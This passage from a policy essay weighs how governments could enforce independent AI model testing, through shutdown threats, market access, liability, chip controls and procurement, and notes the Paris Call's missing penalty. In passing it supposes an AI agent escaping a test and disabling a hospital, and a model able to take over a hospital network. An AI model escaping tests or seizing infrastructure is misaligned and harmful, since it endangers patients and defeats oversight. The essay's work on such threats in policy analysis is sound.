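Inspections don't have to be perfect, but someone has to be able to punish cheating. In the earlier payoff table, catching two cheats in five was enough to make a rival hold back, provided that it trusted the other side somewhat and that cheating carried a heavy penalty.

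### Who could carry out the threat

In June 2026 the United States showed that it can get a leading model shut down almost immediately. It could announce in advance a similar penalty for any developer that refused to take part in common tests. China has the same power over its own developers. So far the US government has preferred the voluntary White House accord for its companies. If both governments decline to threaten such penalties, other countries could only make weaker threats.

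Access to their markets is probably the best of these. Suppose a developer has sales of $100 billion a year, and a strict testing rule would cost it $5 billion. Singapore, with perhaps $1 billion of those sales, can't make the developer comply by closing its market. A group of countries with $30 billion can. But if Washington threatened the group with tariffs and most members dropped out, the developer could afford to ignore the rest.

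Washington would have many opportunities to apply such pressure. Five of its nine partners in the San Francisco Declaration (Australia, Japan, Singapore, the UAE and Britain) had also signed the September call or the Paris Call. News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) cites an American official who expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the declaration within days. Many of the governments most likely to threaten American developers therefore also depend on American chips and models. Closing a market also does nothing to restrict a model that its developer uses only in-house.

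Liability could cover damage caused by a developer's in-house models. If an AI agent escaped from a test in California and disabled a Dutch hospital, a Dutch court could hold the developer responsible wherever the model was running. The governments that signed the Paris Call recognised the need to clarify responsibility for large-scale damage that crosses borders. But a court acts only after the harm, and it can collect damages only from assets within its reach.

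Withholding chips is a stronger threat in principle, but the United States controls most of the supply and is using it to stay ahead. Nvidia's H200 is the best chip that Chinese companies can buy with a licence, and Bessent said they were ordering few because China was trying to build its own. If so, threatening to withhold H200s unless China accepted inspections would put little pressure on China, and each new restriction gives it another reason to do without American chips.

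Other countries could in theory put pressure on American developers by withholding chips. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the chipmaker TSMC is in Taiwan. But both companies depend heavily on American customers and technology, and Taiwan depends on the United States for its security. The San Francisco signatories also promised to coordinate against "supply chain disruptions", and withholding chips would cause one. A cutoff would also take effect slowly, because data centres would keep running the chips they already had.

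Governments can use procurement to press developers to accept testing without a treaty and with hardly any new law. A health ministry can refuse to buy any model whose developer hasn't allowed independent testing, and several ministries can use the same contract. But like the research grants behind the American rules on gene splicing, procurement works only on those who want the money, and a developer with plenty of other customers can turn the ministry down. Governments can also become too invested in a supplier to threaten it. Canada signed the Paris Call alongside companies including Cohere, in which it had recently announced a $1.6 billion investment, according to Global News.

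### Comparing tests needs a threat too

Experimentalists can't avoid the problem of enforcement by leaving the treaty until last. The Paris Call already contains much of their method, including results in a common format and a shared store of tests, but it lacks a penalty default. Developers promised to support independent evaluation only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a developer that refuses doesn't break any law or lose access to any market.

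The law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau told Global News that he did not object to the declaration's content, but that without regulators to follow it up "it will never work." He was arguing for national regulation, but comparing trials also requires regulators who follow up. In the earlier example of three governments testing one model, the developer could have published the mild European result and withheld the British logs if there had been no twelve-month wait.

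A small group of countries can still gain more from trials than from a ceiling on training compute. If the nine governments in the Paris Call capped training compute among themselves, the cap would miss nearly all the leading developers. But they can test any model on sale, with or without its developer's help, and compare their findings. If they discovered that a model could take over a hospital network, they could warn their hospitals the same day, but they would need a credible threat to get the developer to withdraw the model.
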